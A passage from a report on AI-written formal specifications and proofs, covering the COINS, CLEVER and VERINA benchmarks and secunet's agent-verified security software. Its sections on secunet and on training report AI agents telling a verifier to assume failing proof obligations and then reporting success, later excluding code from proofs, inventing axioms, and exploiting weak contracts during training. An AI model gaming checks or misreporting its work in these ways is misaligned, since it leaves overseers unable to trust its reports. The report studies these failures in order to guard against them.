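Verified software has also spread slowly, often for reasons that had little to do with proofs. Python adopted much of Everest's cryptographic code only after a published vulnerability. Microsoft used the project's handshake code for a while but replaced it when its standard Windows library caught up. Product teams wanted readable C code and consistent error codes, and the Azure teams allowed the verified parsers to slow the network by at most 2%. Kleppmann suspects that once the technology works, the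 main obstacle to adoption will be how long people take to realise that it works.

AI removes part of this obstacle. The Everest team mostly wrote new programs and then had to persuade others to switch. Sun and colleagues instead proved existing libraries correct without changing the code that runs, so users of those libraries benefit without installing anything new.

Somebody has to keep the proofs up to date as the code changes, and Sun and colleagues don't know how easy their AI-written proofs will be to maintain. But at $467 a run, a company could afford to generate a new proof for every release, as long as the contracts stayed the same.

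## Whether AI can write specifications and check that they are right

AI can prove a whole library correct, but somebody still has to supply the specifications. Optimists expect AI to write those as well. How well it writes them is harder to measure than how well it proves, because a proof checker rejects bad proofs, while no program can reliably detect a bad specification when nobody has written down exactly what the user wanted. Lahiri (2026) writes in *Intent Formalization* that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

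Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research gives the example of the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user expects 1, 2, 3, 4. Another expects 1, 3, 4, because she wants to drop every number that occurs more than once. Each reading has a precise formal specification, and an AI can prove a program correct against whichever one it picked.

### Soundness and completeness

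A specification is sound if it accepts all correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects all incorrect behaviour. The sorting specification that only required the output to be in order was sound but incomplete, since it also accepted an empty list. A specification that required each item to be larger than the one before would be unsound, because it would reject 1, 3, 3 as the sorted form of 3, 1, 3. (Some researchers use the two words the other way round.)

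Nobody can check every possible behaviour, so researchers estimate both properties with tests. A test consists of an input and a correct output. The specification is sound on the tests if it accepts every such pair. To estimate completeness, the researchers alter the outputs so that they become wrong, and calculate

completeness = altered outputs rejected / all altered outputs.

Lahiri points out that this needs no program, so people can do it before anybody has written one.

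His best example is a specification that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny for finding the common elements of two lists. It required that every item in the result occurs in both lists and that the result contains no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the specification accepts the correct result, 2, 3. It rejects the altered results 2, 3, 4 and 2, 2, 3, but accepts a result that contains only 2 and an empty list, so its completeness on these four alterations is 50%. It would reject all four if it also required every item that occurs in both lists to be in the result. In the same evaluation, automated checks found three specifications that the reviewers had mislabelled and two that contained copying errors.

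The estimate depends on which alterations the tester chooses. If a tester swaps the result to 3, 2 and counts that as wrong, a specification that rightly allows any order gets a lower score. Altered outputs should also resemble the mistakes that people and AI make, which Lahiri considers one of the harder parts of the method.

Tests of outputs can also miss a fault in the precondition. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a specification that accepted every correct output and rejected every wrong one in the tests, even though its precondition excluded every input the program was supposed to handle. Any program meets such a specification, because the specification never requires it to do anything. They constructed this case deliberately and don't know how often AI models make the same mistake.

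### The COINS experiment

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, ICML 2026) introduces COINS, the most careful attempt to score AI-written specifications by tests. COINS uses HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, one of which asks for a function that sorts every third item of a list and leaves the rest in place. Researchers with several years' experience of theorem proving wrote specifications for all 164 in Rocq and reviewed one another's work, which took several person-weeks.

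Six language models then wrote their own specifications for the same exercises. They saw the English description and a working Python solution, so they had less ambiguity to resolve than somebody who starts from a customer's wishes. Each specification went through four stages:

1. Rocq compiles the specification, which exposes faulty syntax and mismatched types.
2. A language model tries to prove that the specification accepts the first correct pair of input and output.
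3. The model tries to prove the same for all the correct pairs, of which there are 756 per exercise on average.
4. The model looks at ten wrong pairs per exercise. If it can prove that the specification accepts any of them, the specification fails.

The researchers produced the wrong pairs by introducing small faults into the Python solutions, such as a minus in place of a plus. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did the proving for all six models because it had done best in a trial on the human-written specifications. The table shows how many specifications passed each stage.

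| Model that wrote the specifications | Compiled | Passed first test | Passed all correct pairs | Passed wrong pairs too | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 128 | 100 | 46 | 46 | 28.05% |
| GPT-5 | 110 | 76 | 25 | 25 | 15.24% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 | 74 | 24 | 24 | 14.63% |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 20 | 7 | 7 | 4.27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 | 25 | 3 | 3 | 1.83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1.22% |

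Many specifications failed to compile in Rocq, before anyone could judge their meaning. Yang and colleagues examined the 156 such failures from the three best models. In 45% of them, the model had confused types, such as natural numbers and integers, and 22% lacked a line that loads a library. A compiler reports such errors at once, but the models seem to have had only one try at each specification.

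Other specifications compiled but were wrong. Claude 4.5 Opus had to specify a function that returns the first of the longest strings in a list. Its specification required every occurrence of the result to come no later than any longest string in the list. If the list is just "a" twice, the second "a" would have to come no later than the first. No program can meet that requirement, so the specification is unsound.

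The wrong pairs eliminated no specifications. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that a specification that passes hundreds of correct pairs is usually precise, at least for simple programs. But a specification that accepts everything would also pass all the correct pairs, so only the last stage tests completeness, and that stage is lenient. The model can judge that a specification rejects a wrong pair without proving it, and a failed attempt to prove acceptance counts in the specification's favour.

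### How much of the score measures proving

Gemini 3 Pro Preview proved all the correct pairs for only 50 of the 164 human-written specifications, or 30.49%. That score would have put the experts first in the table, four exercises ahead of the best model. It is unlikely that more than two-thirds of their reviewed specifications were wrong, so the test probably failed many good ones. A proof attempt can fail because the specification is wrong or because the prover is too weak, and the result alone doesn't show which.

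The large number of tests makes this worse. If a prover succeeded on 99.8% of pairs, independently each time, it would prove all 756 for only about 22% of exercises. Real failures are less independent, since the prover used its first proof as a template for the rest. But it proved the first pair for 75.61% of the human-written specifications, so most of the specifications that failed did so on later pairs.

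Two further experiments also show that both the quality of the specification and the strength of the prover affect the score. In the first, the researchers rewrote their own specifications without recursive functions, and Gemini proved noticeably fewer of them, although both versions describe the same exercises. In the second, each model initially tested its own specifications. Replacing those with human-written ones raised the average success rate by 5.08 percentage points, and letting Gemini do the proving instead raised it by 3.05.

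Yang and colleagues also compared the models' specifications directly with the experts'. For each exercise, they took the passing specification from the highest-ranked model that had one. This gave 59 specifications, against 50 from the experts. The comparison favors the models because together they had six tries at each exercise; the best single model passed 46. The models and the experts both had a passing specification for 29 exercises. Gemini proved the two specifications equivalent for 9 of these and proved one direction of the equivalence for 3 more, which turned out on inspection to be equivalent too. The other 17 remain undecided.

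The models succeeded on 30 exercises where the experts didn't, and the experts succeeded on 21 where the models didn't. Yang and colleagues suggest that people and models have complementary strengths. Each side may equally have happened to phrase different specifications in a way that suited the prover.

COINS is therefore more reliable for ranking the models than for estimating how often each one writes a correct specification. A specification must compile to be right, so the share of Gemini's specifications that were right probably lies between 28% and 78%. The newest of these models date from late 2025, and provers have improved greatly since then. Rerunning the test with a current prover would narrow that range a good deal, which is one way cheap automated proving helps with specifications.

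### CLEVER and its faulty answers

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adapted 161 of the same exercises to Lean and set a stricter test. A model must write a specification from the English description alone, and then prove it equivalent to a human-written reference that it hadn't seen while writing. In the original evaluation, the best set-up did this for 3 of the 161 exercises. Only one exercise was completed through to a program with a proof.

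*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the test with agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The agents could compile their work and search Lean's library, and this time every specification compiled. Claude, the best of the three, matched the reference on 67 exercises over three rounds and completed the full route on up to 59. The comparison with 2025 isn't exact, because the agents also had better tools and more time.

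Most of the remaining failures came from the reference specifications rather than the agents. An agent that couldn't prove equivalence had to explain why, and it usually reported that the reference was wrong. Sosso and colleagues concluded that 80 of the 161 references were arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. Nair and colleagues describe a reference for the area of a triangle in which a misplaced condition removes every constraint unless the base is zero. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, it accepts an area of 999. A model had written the ordinary formula, half the base times the height, which could not be proved equivalent to this reference.

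For another 13 exercises, the description allowed a sensible reading that differed from the reference. To get around this, Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for every admissible reading of the 105 exercises it hadn't matched in the second round. Claude wrote 290 specifications, of which 15 matched.

The researchers also counted how often a specification was valid, meaning a defensible reading of the description whether or not it matched the reference. Claude wrote a valid specification for 98.8% of exercises in at least one of three rounds, and for 97.5% in its best single round. The best single-round figures for GPT-5.4 and Kimi were 87.0% and 76.4%. These figures are less independent than the others because a fresh copy of each agent judged its own model's specifications, although the researchers inspected Claude's. On a stricter measure, Claude proved its specification equivalent to the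 reference for 65 (81%) of the 80 references that survived the audit.

In the earlier arithmetic, q stood for the share of specifications that are adequate, and 0.8 was a reasonable guess. On short exercises, the best models of early 2026 seem to reach at least 0.8, while the human-written reference specifications in CLEVER reached about 0.5. But the exercises are old and widely published, so they were very probably in the models' training data.

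### VERINA and faults in the test software

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 189 Lean programming tasks and doesn't require a proof that a specification is equivalent to the reference. According to Sosso and colleagues, the benchmark first uses an AI prover to try to determine whether the two agree. This rarely works, so most of the scoring relies on tests.

In September 2026, Nair and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write specifications for all these tasks in four different set-ups. In the best set-up, the specifications passed every test on 95 of the 189 tasks. But of the 469 failures recorded across the four set-ups, 357 came with an error in the test software, and the other 112 didn't contain enough evidence to establish a real fault. One set-up recorded no passes, although Lean had accepted 173 of its specifications.

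One task asked for a function that removes duplicates from a list and sorts what is left. GPT-5.6 Sol's specification forbade repeats, so it excluded 2, 2, 5 as a result. But the software recorded that the specification had rejected none of the 15 wrong outputs, because Lean had no procedure for evaluating a condition phrased that way. The number of correct specifications may therefore be much higher than the 95 that passed.

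### Asking the user

Since only users know what they want, the most direct way to validate a specification is to ask them. Few users can read a formal specification, but most can judge an example. A system called TiCoder, which Lahiri helped to develop, works as follows:

1. The user describes a function in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes several candidate programs and some tests.
3. TiCoder looks for an input on which the candidates disagree.
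4. It shows the user that input with a possible output, and the user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined".
5. TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the answer, ranks the rest and asks again.

Suppose a user asks for the shared elements of two lists. TiCoder might show the user an example in which the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 give 2, 2. If the user rejects this, the result should contain each number only once. People can also check a formal specification against the approved examples.

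In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder, up from 40% without it. They also found the work less demanding. Lahiri calls the study small, and it used benchmark problems. It measured whether developers could tell good code from bad, which is easier than finding everything a specification leaves out.

TiCoder generates these questions only where the candidates differ, so it generates none about a mistake they all share, such as the hospital's wrong sorting order. A careful designer would therefore also show the user some examples on which all the candidates agree. Users can also be undecided, as with the patient who scores 4 and has waited five hours. They can truthfully answer "undefined", but that leaves the specification unfinished. Each answer also settles only one example, so a large program could need more answers than users are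 willing to give.

### Testing and fuzzing

Fuzzing means running software on many random inputs to see what goes wrong. Alastair Donaldson of Imperial College London, who spent much of his career fuzzing graphics software, argues in a memoir of his move between fuzzing and proof that reviewing and testing specifications, including by fuzzing, matters more now that AI writes the proofs (Donaldson, 2026). To fuzz a specification, a tester generates random inputs, obtains a correct output for each, and checks that the specification accepts it. The tester then alters the outputs and checks that the specification rejects them. A person examines every unexpected result.

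An old program, if one exists, can supply the correct outputs, but any mistakes it makes will be included. Otherwise somebody has to work them out by hand, which limits their number. Many specifications also can't be run directly, because they contain conditions on infinitely many values. Lahiri reports techniques for evaluating some of these on particular inputs, but says that existing tools still handle recursive definitions poorly.

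Pairs of inputs and outputs also can't be used to check anything else about a program, so they wouldn't have revealed that the specifications in the AxDafny experiment put no limit on running time. Tests may find only a modest share even of the faults they can in principle detect. Sosso and colleagues report that an earlier study, using automatic tests of CLEVER's specifications, flagged 18 entries as defective, while their own audit found 80 flawed references.

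### Comparing independently written specifications

Their audit found so many because it compared specifications with one another. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this method. A prover looks for a case where two specifications differ and a person decides which is right, so nobody has to know the correct outputs in advance.

The comparison has a logical trap. CLEVER treats specifications P and Q as equivalent if, for every program f,

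(P holds for f on all inputs) if and only if (Q holds for f on all inputs).

Two specifications P and Q can be compared by proving that every program f meets P if and only if it meets Q. If no program can meet either specification, both sides are false for every f, so the statement is true however different P and Q are. Claude proved two such empty equivalences during the audit. The fix is to compare the specifications input by input, or to require an actual program that meets each one.

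Comparing two specifications can also miss mistakes that they share. In a few cases, an agent's specification matched a flawed reference because the agent had reproduced the reference's error or reused a faulty definition that came with the exercise. Shared mistakes are less likely when the authors are independent, but two language models that learned from much the same text are only partly independent. When two specifications differ because the description is ambiguous, more proving won't help, since only the user can choose between them.

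### Review by a second model

A reviewing model can read the description and the specification and look for a case where they conflict. It works best if it has to produce a concrete counterexample, because a person or a program can check one. Sosso and colleagues' results suggest that models are now good at this on short exercises. Between them, GPT-5.4 and Kimi faulted 77 of the 81 entries that the audit had classed as flawed using only Claude's verdicts. They also faulted 8 of the 80 sound references, but 5 of those belonged to exercises with an ambiguous description.

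The reviewers had an advantage because each was comparing the reference with a specification of its own. They also had a complete description of a small task. If people want a review because they don't trust the model that wrote the specification, another copy of that model is a bad choice of reviewer, since it may have the same fault.

### When one AI writes both the specification and the proof

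Trying to prove a program correct can reveal that its specification is contradictory or too strict, because no reasonable program meets such a specification. The proof fails, and the AI has to look again. The attempt is less likely to reveal that a specification is too weak, because a weaker specification is easier to prove. Narrowing the precondition also makes the proof easier. An AI that revises both the program and the specification until the checker accepts them will therefore tend to end up with weak specifications, even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

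The CLEVER audit shows that a successful proof does little to reveal weak specifications. When Claude tried to prove programs correct against the flawed reference specifications, it noticed a flaw in about half of them. For 34 others, it produced a program and a valid proof without noticing the flaw. Most of Claude's own faulty specifications also lacked a constraint, the kind of fault that a proof is least likely to expose.

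Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, call the result "vacuous verification". They had models write Dafny programs together with the specifications, and Gemma 4-31B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, got 10 of 11 competition problems past the verifier. To guard against trivial specifications, the researchers also ran the programs on external test cases. These tests catch a program that does nothing useful, but they miss a weak specification attached to a correct program. Such a specification gives no protection when somebody later changes the program.

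Bursuc and colleagues' safeguard stops the prover from editing the specification, but it helps here only if somebody has approved the specification first. Whenever a definition is then changed because a proof attempt showed it was awkward, somebody has to approve the change too.

### From short functions to whole systems

Nearly all of this evidence concerns functions that take an input and return an output. Real software also stores data, waits for other programs and does several things at once. Lahiri asks what a postcondition would mean for a program that responds to events as they happen. Suppose two nurses open the same patient's record, and each saves a change. The function that saves a record can meet its specification both times even though the second save overwrites the first nurse's change. Somebody would have to specify what should happen when both nurses save changes, and none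 of the benchmarks above tests whether AI would think to do so.

Results beyond short functions are mixed. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) used a verifier whose specifications must also describe how a program uses memory. The models preserved the intended behaviour in over 91% of their specifications, but only 31.4% of the attempts passed the verifier. Some of this gap may reflect weak proving, as in COINS, and the best model in the study was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now old. *LiveFMBench* (2026) reports that models and agents failed to produce correct formal specifications even under best-effort conditions.

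Lahiri describes more encouraging work. One system verified nearly all the functions in 11 modules for storing data. Another translated the English standards for 20 network formats into formal definitions, from which software generated verified parsers. In large Java projects, AI-written postconditions caught one in eight of several hundred real bugs. That is useful for so little effort, but specifications that miss most of the bugs are far from complete.

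A system's size matters less than the number of specifications that somebody has to trust. In the cryptographic library that Sun and colleagues verified, these were mainly the outer contracts. If a system has 20 such contracts and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only about 36%, assuming the errors are independent. If people check each one, that may be acceptable for a records system, but hardly for one that lives depend on.

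Some large systems have unusually clear specifications. Donaldson's current project aims to verify the software that runs language models for their users. A model's next word is an exact mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text, so the software has to compute that function, whatever shortcuts it takes for speed. An AI could probably help write this specification, and people could test it against a simple, slow implementation.

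The methods work for safety properties only to the extent that people can label examples. An administrator can easily say whether an intern should be able to delete a list, so questions and tests should work about as well there as they do for short functions. For the robot that helps an elderly man at home, people could label many situations as harmful or harmless, but they would disagree about some and fail to imagine others. "The assistant must not manipulate its users" is harder still, because a manipulated user may approve of what the assistant did. Somebody else would have to label the conversations, and there is no agreed standard for doing so yet.

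## What happens when the proof is correct and the specification is wrong

Some faulty specifications will get past every reviewer, and an AI can then prove that a faulty program meets one of them. The harm depends on whether anything besides the proof exposes the fault. The most detailed evidence comes from secunet, a German security company where AI agents wrote and verified a large collection of software.

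### Security software that AI agents wrote and verified

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports that the collection has 77,700 lines of code. It includes encryption routines, schemes designed to withstand quantum computers, a chat program, and the protocols behind secure websites, remote logins and private networks. The agents worked in SPARK, a part of the programming language Ada that suits verification. SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, breaks a proof into obligations, separate statements such as "this index never runs past the end of the array". Automatic solvers settled nearly all of the 49,280 obligations, and an agent proved the remaining few in Isabelle.

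The first agent ran on GPT-5.5 and a later one on Claude Opus 4.8. They wrote the contracts as well as the code and the proofs. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the specifications but didn't write any. (The exception is a hash map, a kind of lookup table, for which a person had written both the code and the contracts.)

The proofs establish much more about some modules than about others:

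| Software | What GNATprove established | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-2 and SHA-3 hashing, AES encryption, X25519 key exchange | Functional correctness | Official test cases |
| Hash map | Functional correctness | Unit tests |
| Certificate authority | Functional correctness of the parsers; no run-time errors in the code that handles signatures | Unit tests; use over a secure connection |
| ML-KEM, ML-DSA, FrodoKEM, XMSS and LMS (quantum-resistant schemes) | No run-time errors | Official test cases |
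| TLS 1.3 (secure websites) and the chat program | No run-time errors | Official test cases; connections to OpenSSL and a public chat server |
| IKEv2 (private networks) and SSH (remote logins) | No run-time errors | Connections to independent programs |

Proving functional correctness was feasible where the mathematics was simple enough for the agents to write a separate model of the right answer. For the quantum-resistant schemes and the protocols, GNATprove mostly proved the absence of generic faults, such as overflows and out-of-bounds array reads. No proof covers the security of any protocol. For LMS, a signature scheme, GNATprove also proved that a signature made with a fresh key passes the scheme's own check, but a scheme that accepted every signature, including forgeries, would also meet that requirement.

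Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less time than comparable verification by hand. The estimate rests on a single comparison, which he calls illustrative. A junior developer needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write FrodoKEM and prove it free of run-time errors, whereas supervising the agents took about six hours. Philipp lowers the resulting factor of 40 to 20 to allow for reviews and for work on the agents' instruction file. The comparison doesn't measure the effort of proving functional correctness, because neither version of FrodoKEM included such a proof. The agents could finish FrodoKEM with so little supervision partly because nobody had to specify what it should compute.

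### Two defects that passed every proof

FrodoKEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and its standard defines several sizes. One step packs the bits of a message into a series of numbers. The agent's code always put two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. GNATprove had proved that the code never overflowed or read outside its memory, but no contract specified how many bits belonged in each number. The defect was found when the code passed the official test cases for the smallest size but failed those for the larger ones.

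By Philipp's own account of what the agents proved, FrodoKEM had no functional specification. He describes the case as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but it is more accurate to call the specification missing. A functional specification would have helped only if its author had read the standard correctly. An agent that believes every size uses two bits may well write that belief into the contract.

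The other defect was in SSH. The protocol makes each encryption key by hashing four items in a fixed order: the shared secret, a hash of the earlier exchange, a letter that identifies the key, and a session identifier. The agent's code swapped the second and third items. Again GNATprove had ruled out run-time errors, but nobody had written a formal specification of the order. The opening handshake with OpenSSH, a widely used independent program, succeeded because it doesn't depend on these keys, but the first encrypted packet did not decrypt correctly. If the agent had tested its program only against another copy of the same program, both copies would have made the same wrong keys and communicated successfully.

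Both defects were easy to notice once somebody ran the right test, because two programs with different keys can't decrypt each other's messages. A fault that weakens encryption without changing the message format doesn't cause that failure. For example, the secunet software gets its random numbers from the operating system through code that GNATprove doesn't examine. If those numbers were predictable, an attacker could guess the keys, but every connection to OpenSSH would still work. Finding these two defects therefore gives little indication of how many faults remain that don't break connections.

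### Agents that silence an obligation

The agents also sometimes avoided a proof they couldn't finish. In the first version of ML-KEM, an agent told the verifier to assume several failing proof obligations were true, then reported success. This is specification gaming, or satisfying the letter of a check while defeating its purpose. Philipp says human review caught it. The agents stopped after he added a rule against it to their instructions, but they later excluded code from the proof in many places instead. Some exclusions are legitimate, such as those for code that handles network connections, so he left them to human reviewers rather than banning them automatically.

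Sun and colleagues had seen the same behaviour in their cryptographic library, where an AI invented axioms, and they solved it with software that enforced the ban. That works because a tool can list every assumption and every excluded piece of code for a person to review. A weak contract doesn't appear on any such list, because the proof that the code meets it is complete.

### When training rewards finished proofs

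The secunet agents were told to write good software. The incentive to exploit a weak specification is stronger when a company trains a model by rewarding it whenever the checker accepts. In Tan's Dafny experiment, the training software compared the contracts before and after the model's edits and blocked known ways of switching off the verifier. The model still found answers that scored well without solving the task. For a packing problem whose contract required only that the result not be negative, it returned zero.

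Tan closely inspected only five tasks, so nobody knows what share of the improvement came from answers like this. He then had Claude Opus 4.5 grade all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark and kept the 1,149 that seemed faithful to their descriptions and not too easy. A new training run on these peaked at an average reward of 24.7% and ended at 9.7%. The scores were lower partly because the tasks were harder. A larger model that could read the verifier's error messages and try four times verified 31.1%.

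*Checking the Checkers* (2026) helps explain why weak specifications are so easy to exploit. It collects experiments in which researchers trained models with imperfect checkers. In one, the checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained a certain word, and the share of problems the model really solved at the first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the checker made the same mistake only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. A proof checker is perfectly consistent, which is normally a great advantage. But if a specification permits a useless program, the checker will accept that program every time, so a model in training can quickly learn to write it.

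Locking the contract in advance prevents only tampering. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a training set-up in which the model can't edit the contract, and the software computes the reward from records the model can't fake. But the contract is then the only statement of what the program is for, so if it is weak, the model has no other source for what the user wanted.

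Filtering out bad contracts helps, but the obvious filters miss most of them. *ExVerus* (2026) found that many tasks in a machine-made collection had conditions that were always true. A majority vote over five language-model answers about each task left 67 good ones. Trivial contracts, such as those with always-true conditions, are the easiest bad ones to spot. *Re:Form* (2025) examined 115 failures of a small model trained to write Dafny programs with their contracts. The contract was too weak in 60 cases and trivial in only 4. In the other 51, the verifier couldn't complete the proof. A filter for trivial contracts alone would have caught 4 of the 64 that required too little.

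The habit can also spread between models. In another experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, six models first learned from another model's examples, only 1.2% of which contained exploits. Two of the six started exploiting the checker within 100 steps of further training. A company that trains its prover on carelessly written contracts may therefore get one that looks for weaknesses in careful contracts too, although nobody seems to have tested this for proofs.

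### Other ways an accepted proof can mislead

Some proofs mislead because the specification is wrong, and others because the proving tool is faulty. Repairing the tool fixes only the second problem.

| What goes wrong | Example | Can better tools fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem is accidentally trivial | "If the program finishes, its answer is right" is true of a program that never finishes | Seldom; this is a specification problem |
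| The proof concerns a simplified copy | An AI rewrites a complicated program, drops the awkward cases and verifies the new version | Often, if a tool can verify the original |
| The proof uses an added axiom | An AI assumes the very fact it had to prove | Yes |
| The proof exploits a flaw in the tools | A bug makes the checker accept a false statement | Yes, one bug at a time |

Checking for contradictions would not reveal the gap in the theorem about a program that never finishes. Someone has to notice that the theorem doesn't cover running time and ask for a second one that does.

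A simplified copy is dangerous because the bugs people worry about tend to be in the complicated parts that the AI removed. Tools such as Verus and GNATprove avoid most of this problem by working on the code that programmers compile. Many popular languages have no such tool, though, and building one requires specifying how the language itself behaves. A smaller gap remains even in SPARK, because GNATprove reasons about the source code, while an unverified compiler produces the machine code that runs.

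Lean already has good defences against added axioms. The Lean Language Reference describes checks of increasing strictness. A double tick in the editor means the kernel has accepted the current theorem, although an earlier result it relies on may be unfinished. A command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on exposes unfinished proofs and unauthorised assumptions. Another tool replays the stored proofs through the kernel, which catches any theorem that code added without a kernel check. The strictest check is comparator, which compares the result with a separately written statement.

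*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, shows why a proof's list of axioms is worth reading. It presents a tiny Lean "proof" of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The "proof" exploited a flaw outside Lean's kernel, and the Lean team quickly repaired that flaw. Listing the axioms would have revealed an extra one, which meant that the proof relied on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

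A flaw in the kernel leaves no such trace. A "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved claim about whole numbers, exposed one of the two kernel bugs that Lean's developers repaired in July 2026. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance and published it on 25 July. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False" and reported the bug, and the developers released a repair within the hour. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic, points out that the disproof had also passed the independent checker nanoda and that other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had bugs of this kind.

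Engineers are making such cases rarer. Comparator can now run nanoda in addition to the official kernel (Reservoir, *Comparator*). In January 2026, Joachim Breitner described a public arena that tests independent checkers on good and bad proofs (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026). *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents an independent checker that takes only 20 to 50% longer than the official one, which makes a second check practical.

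Even the strictest proof check doesn't catch a wrong theorem statement. The Lean manual includes human error or misleading presentation in the trusted statement among the things that can still go wrong after such a check. As proof tools improve, problems with the statement will probably cause a growing share of the remaining failures.

### Where the bugs in verified distributed systems lay

An older study supports a more favourable view of verification. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, including Microsoft's IronFleet. In a distributed system, several computers act as one service and keep working when some of them fail. The rules they use to coordinate, called protocols, are hard to program correctly.

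"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. The researchers found none in the verified protocols, although they searched for more than eight months. In four comparable systems without proofs, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year.

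Most of the shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the outside world. One server was written to expect each client request in one piece, and it crashed when part of a request arrived late. Nine of the eleven bugs could make a server crash or hang, so users would have lost the service even though every proof about the protocol still held.

IronFleet's specification didn't require the service to carry out each request exactly once, although the program did so. To show that the omission mattered, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the protection against duplicates, and the altered program still passed verification. If the requests were bank transfers, a customer could have paid twice. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and had a different understanding of the property they were proving, and they added a comment to the code to clarify this.

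The other specification bug was in an example program, which tested a condition right after making sure it was true. One of the tool bugs was worse. If the prover crashed, a supporting program could report that any code had passed, even code that asserted something false. This bug was not in the verifier's reasoning core.

Three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, and neither specification bug made the existing servers return wrong results. But a similar pattern appeared at secunet nine years later. In both cases, the defects were where no proof applied, and the proofs did exclude the faults that the specifications covered.

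### Unjustified confidence or fewer places for errors

People can read this record as a warning or as good news. The worry is that easy automated proofs will make people trust software more than they should. *Lean* (De Moura, 2026), a set of slides by Lean's creator, describes the AI-written compression library lean-zip as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." But the library's main theorem covers only inputs below a size limit, and two weeks later a tester reported two bugs. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a discussion on the forum Hacker News, quotes her conclusion that the proofs covered neither. One was the memory fault in Lean's runtime, and the other, which let an attacker stop the program from working, came from a missing specification. One commenter objected that the headline was also misleading, since she had found no error in the proved code.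 If specialists and their readers can overestimate or underestimate what a proof covers, a hospital manager who buys "verified" software has little chance of judging it correctly.

Experts may do better, but that isn't certain. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a bet on whether, within a year, an AI-generated proof of a significant result will pass comparator despite a flaw that takes experienced Lean users at least 48 hours to find.

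On a hopeful reading, a proof leaves fewer places for undetected errors. Fonseca and colleagues argue that one programming mistake is enough to cause a failure in ordinary software, while a specified property of verified code can fail only if there is a programming mistake and also a mistake in the specification or the verifier that happens to mask it. Two independent mistakes seldom match in this way. Reviewers can also concentrate on the specification and the unverified edges, which came to only a few hundred lines each in the three prototypes.

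Whether mistakes in the specification and the program are independent depends on who writes the program. As an invented example, suppose that 20 specifications in 100 fail to exclude a certain fault, and that an honest programmer makes this fault in one program out of ten. About 2 programs in 100 will then contain a fault that the proof misses. If an AI has learned through training to use whatever the specification permits, all 20 programs written to the faulty specifications could contain it. The redundancy argument therefore applies to human programmers and well-behaved agents, but not to a model that searches for the easiest program the checker will accept. Lean's developers warn in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that "Reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut."

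For software like secunet's, the hopeful reading seems right as long as the company keeps its tests. The proofs excluded classes of memory fault, and the official test cases and OpenSSH exposed two of the remaining mistakes. If secunet had dropped those tests because every proof obligation had passed, it could have shipped an encoder that fails at the larger sizes and a login program that can't log in to any other implementation. Supervising the agents on FrodoKEM took about 234 hours less than the junior developer's work. If somebody who hadn't seen the code spent 40 of those hours writing a functional contract from the standard, the project would still save about 194 hours.

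Philipp proposes an easier way to get independence, in which several agents separately derive programs and tests from the same standard. He also wants standards bodies to publish formal specifications alongside their prose, which could have exposed both defects in his project as failed proofs. Both remedies need an existing standard, and the tests that caught his defects also came from outside the project. A company building the first system of its kind has no official test cases and no existing implementation like OpenSSH to connect to, so a wrong specification could go unnoticed until the system causes harm.

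## Whether the safety of an AI model can be stated formally

Secunet could compare its software with published standards for encryption and remote logins. AI models have no comparable standard for safe behaviour, so anyone who wants to prove something about a model first has to choose a property and state it formally. It is easy to specify the format of a model's answers but extremely hard to specify the harm they might do.

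### Output format

Suppose the hospital uses a language model M to turn nurses' notes into records, each with a name, an arrival time and an urgency score from 1 to 5. Let L be the set of all records in this format, plus a standard error message. The property is:

*For every input p, the output M(p) is in L.*

A small program can check each of the model's outputs and replace any that doesn't meet the specification with an error message. A proof about that program then covers the whole system, however unpredictable the model is, so nobody has to prove that the model itself meets the specification.

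The property does not require the record to be accurate. A record with a score of 1 for a heart attack still has the correct format, and a system that always returns the error message also meets the specification.

### Robustness to small changes

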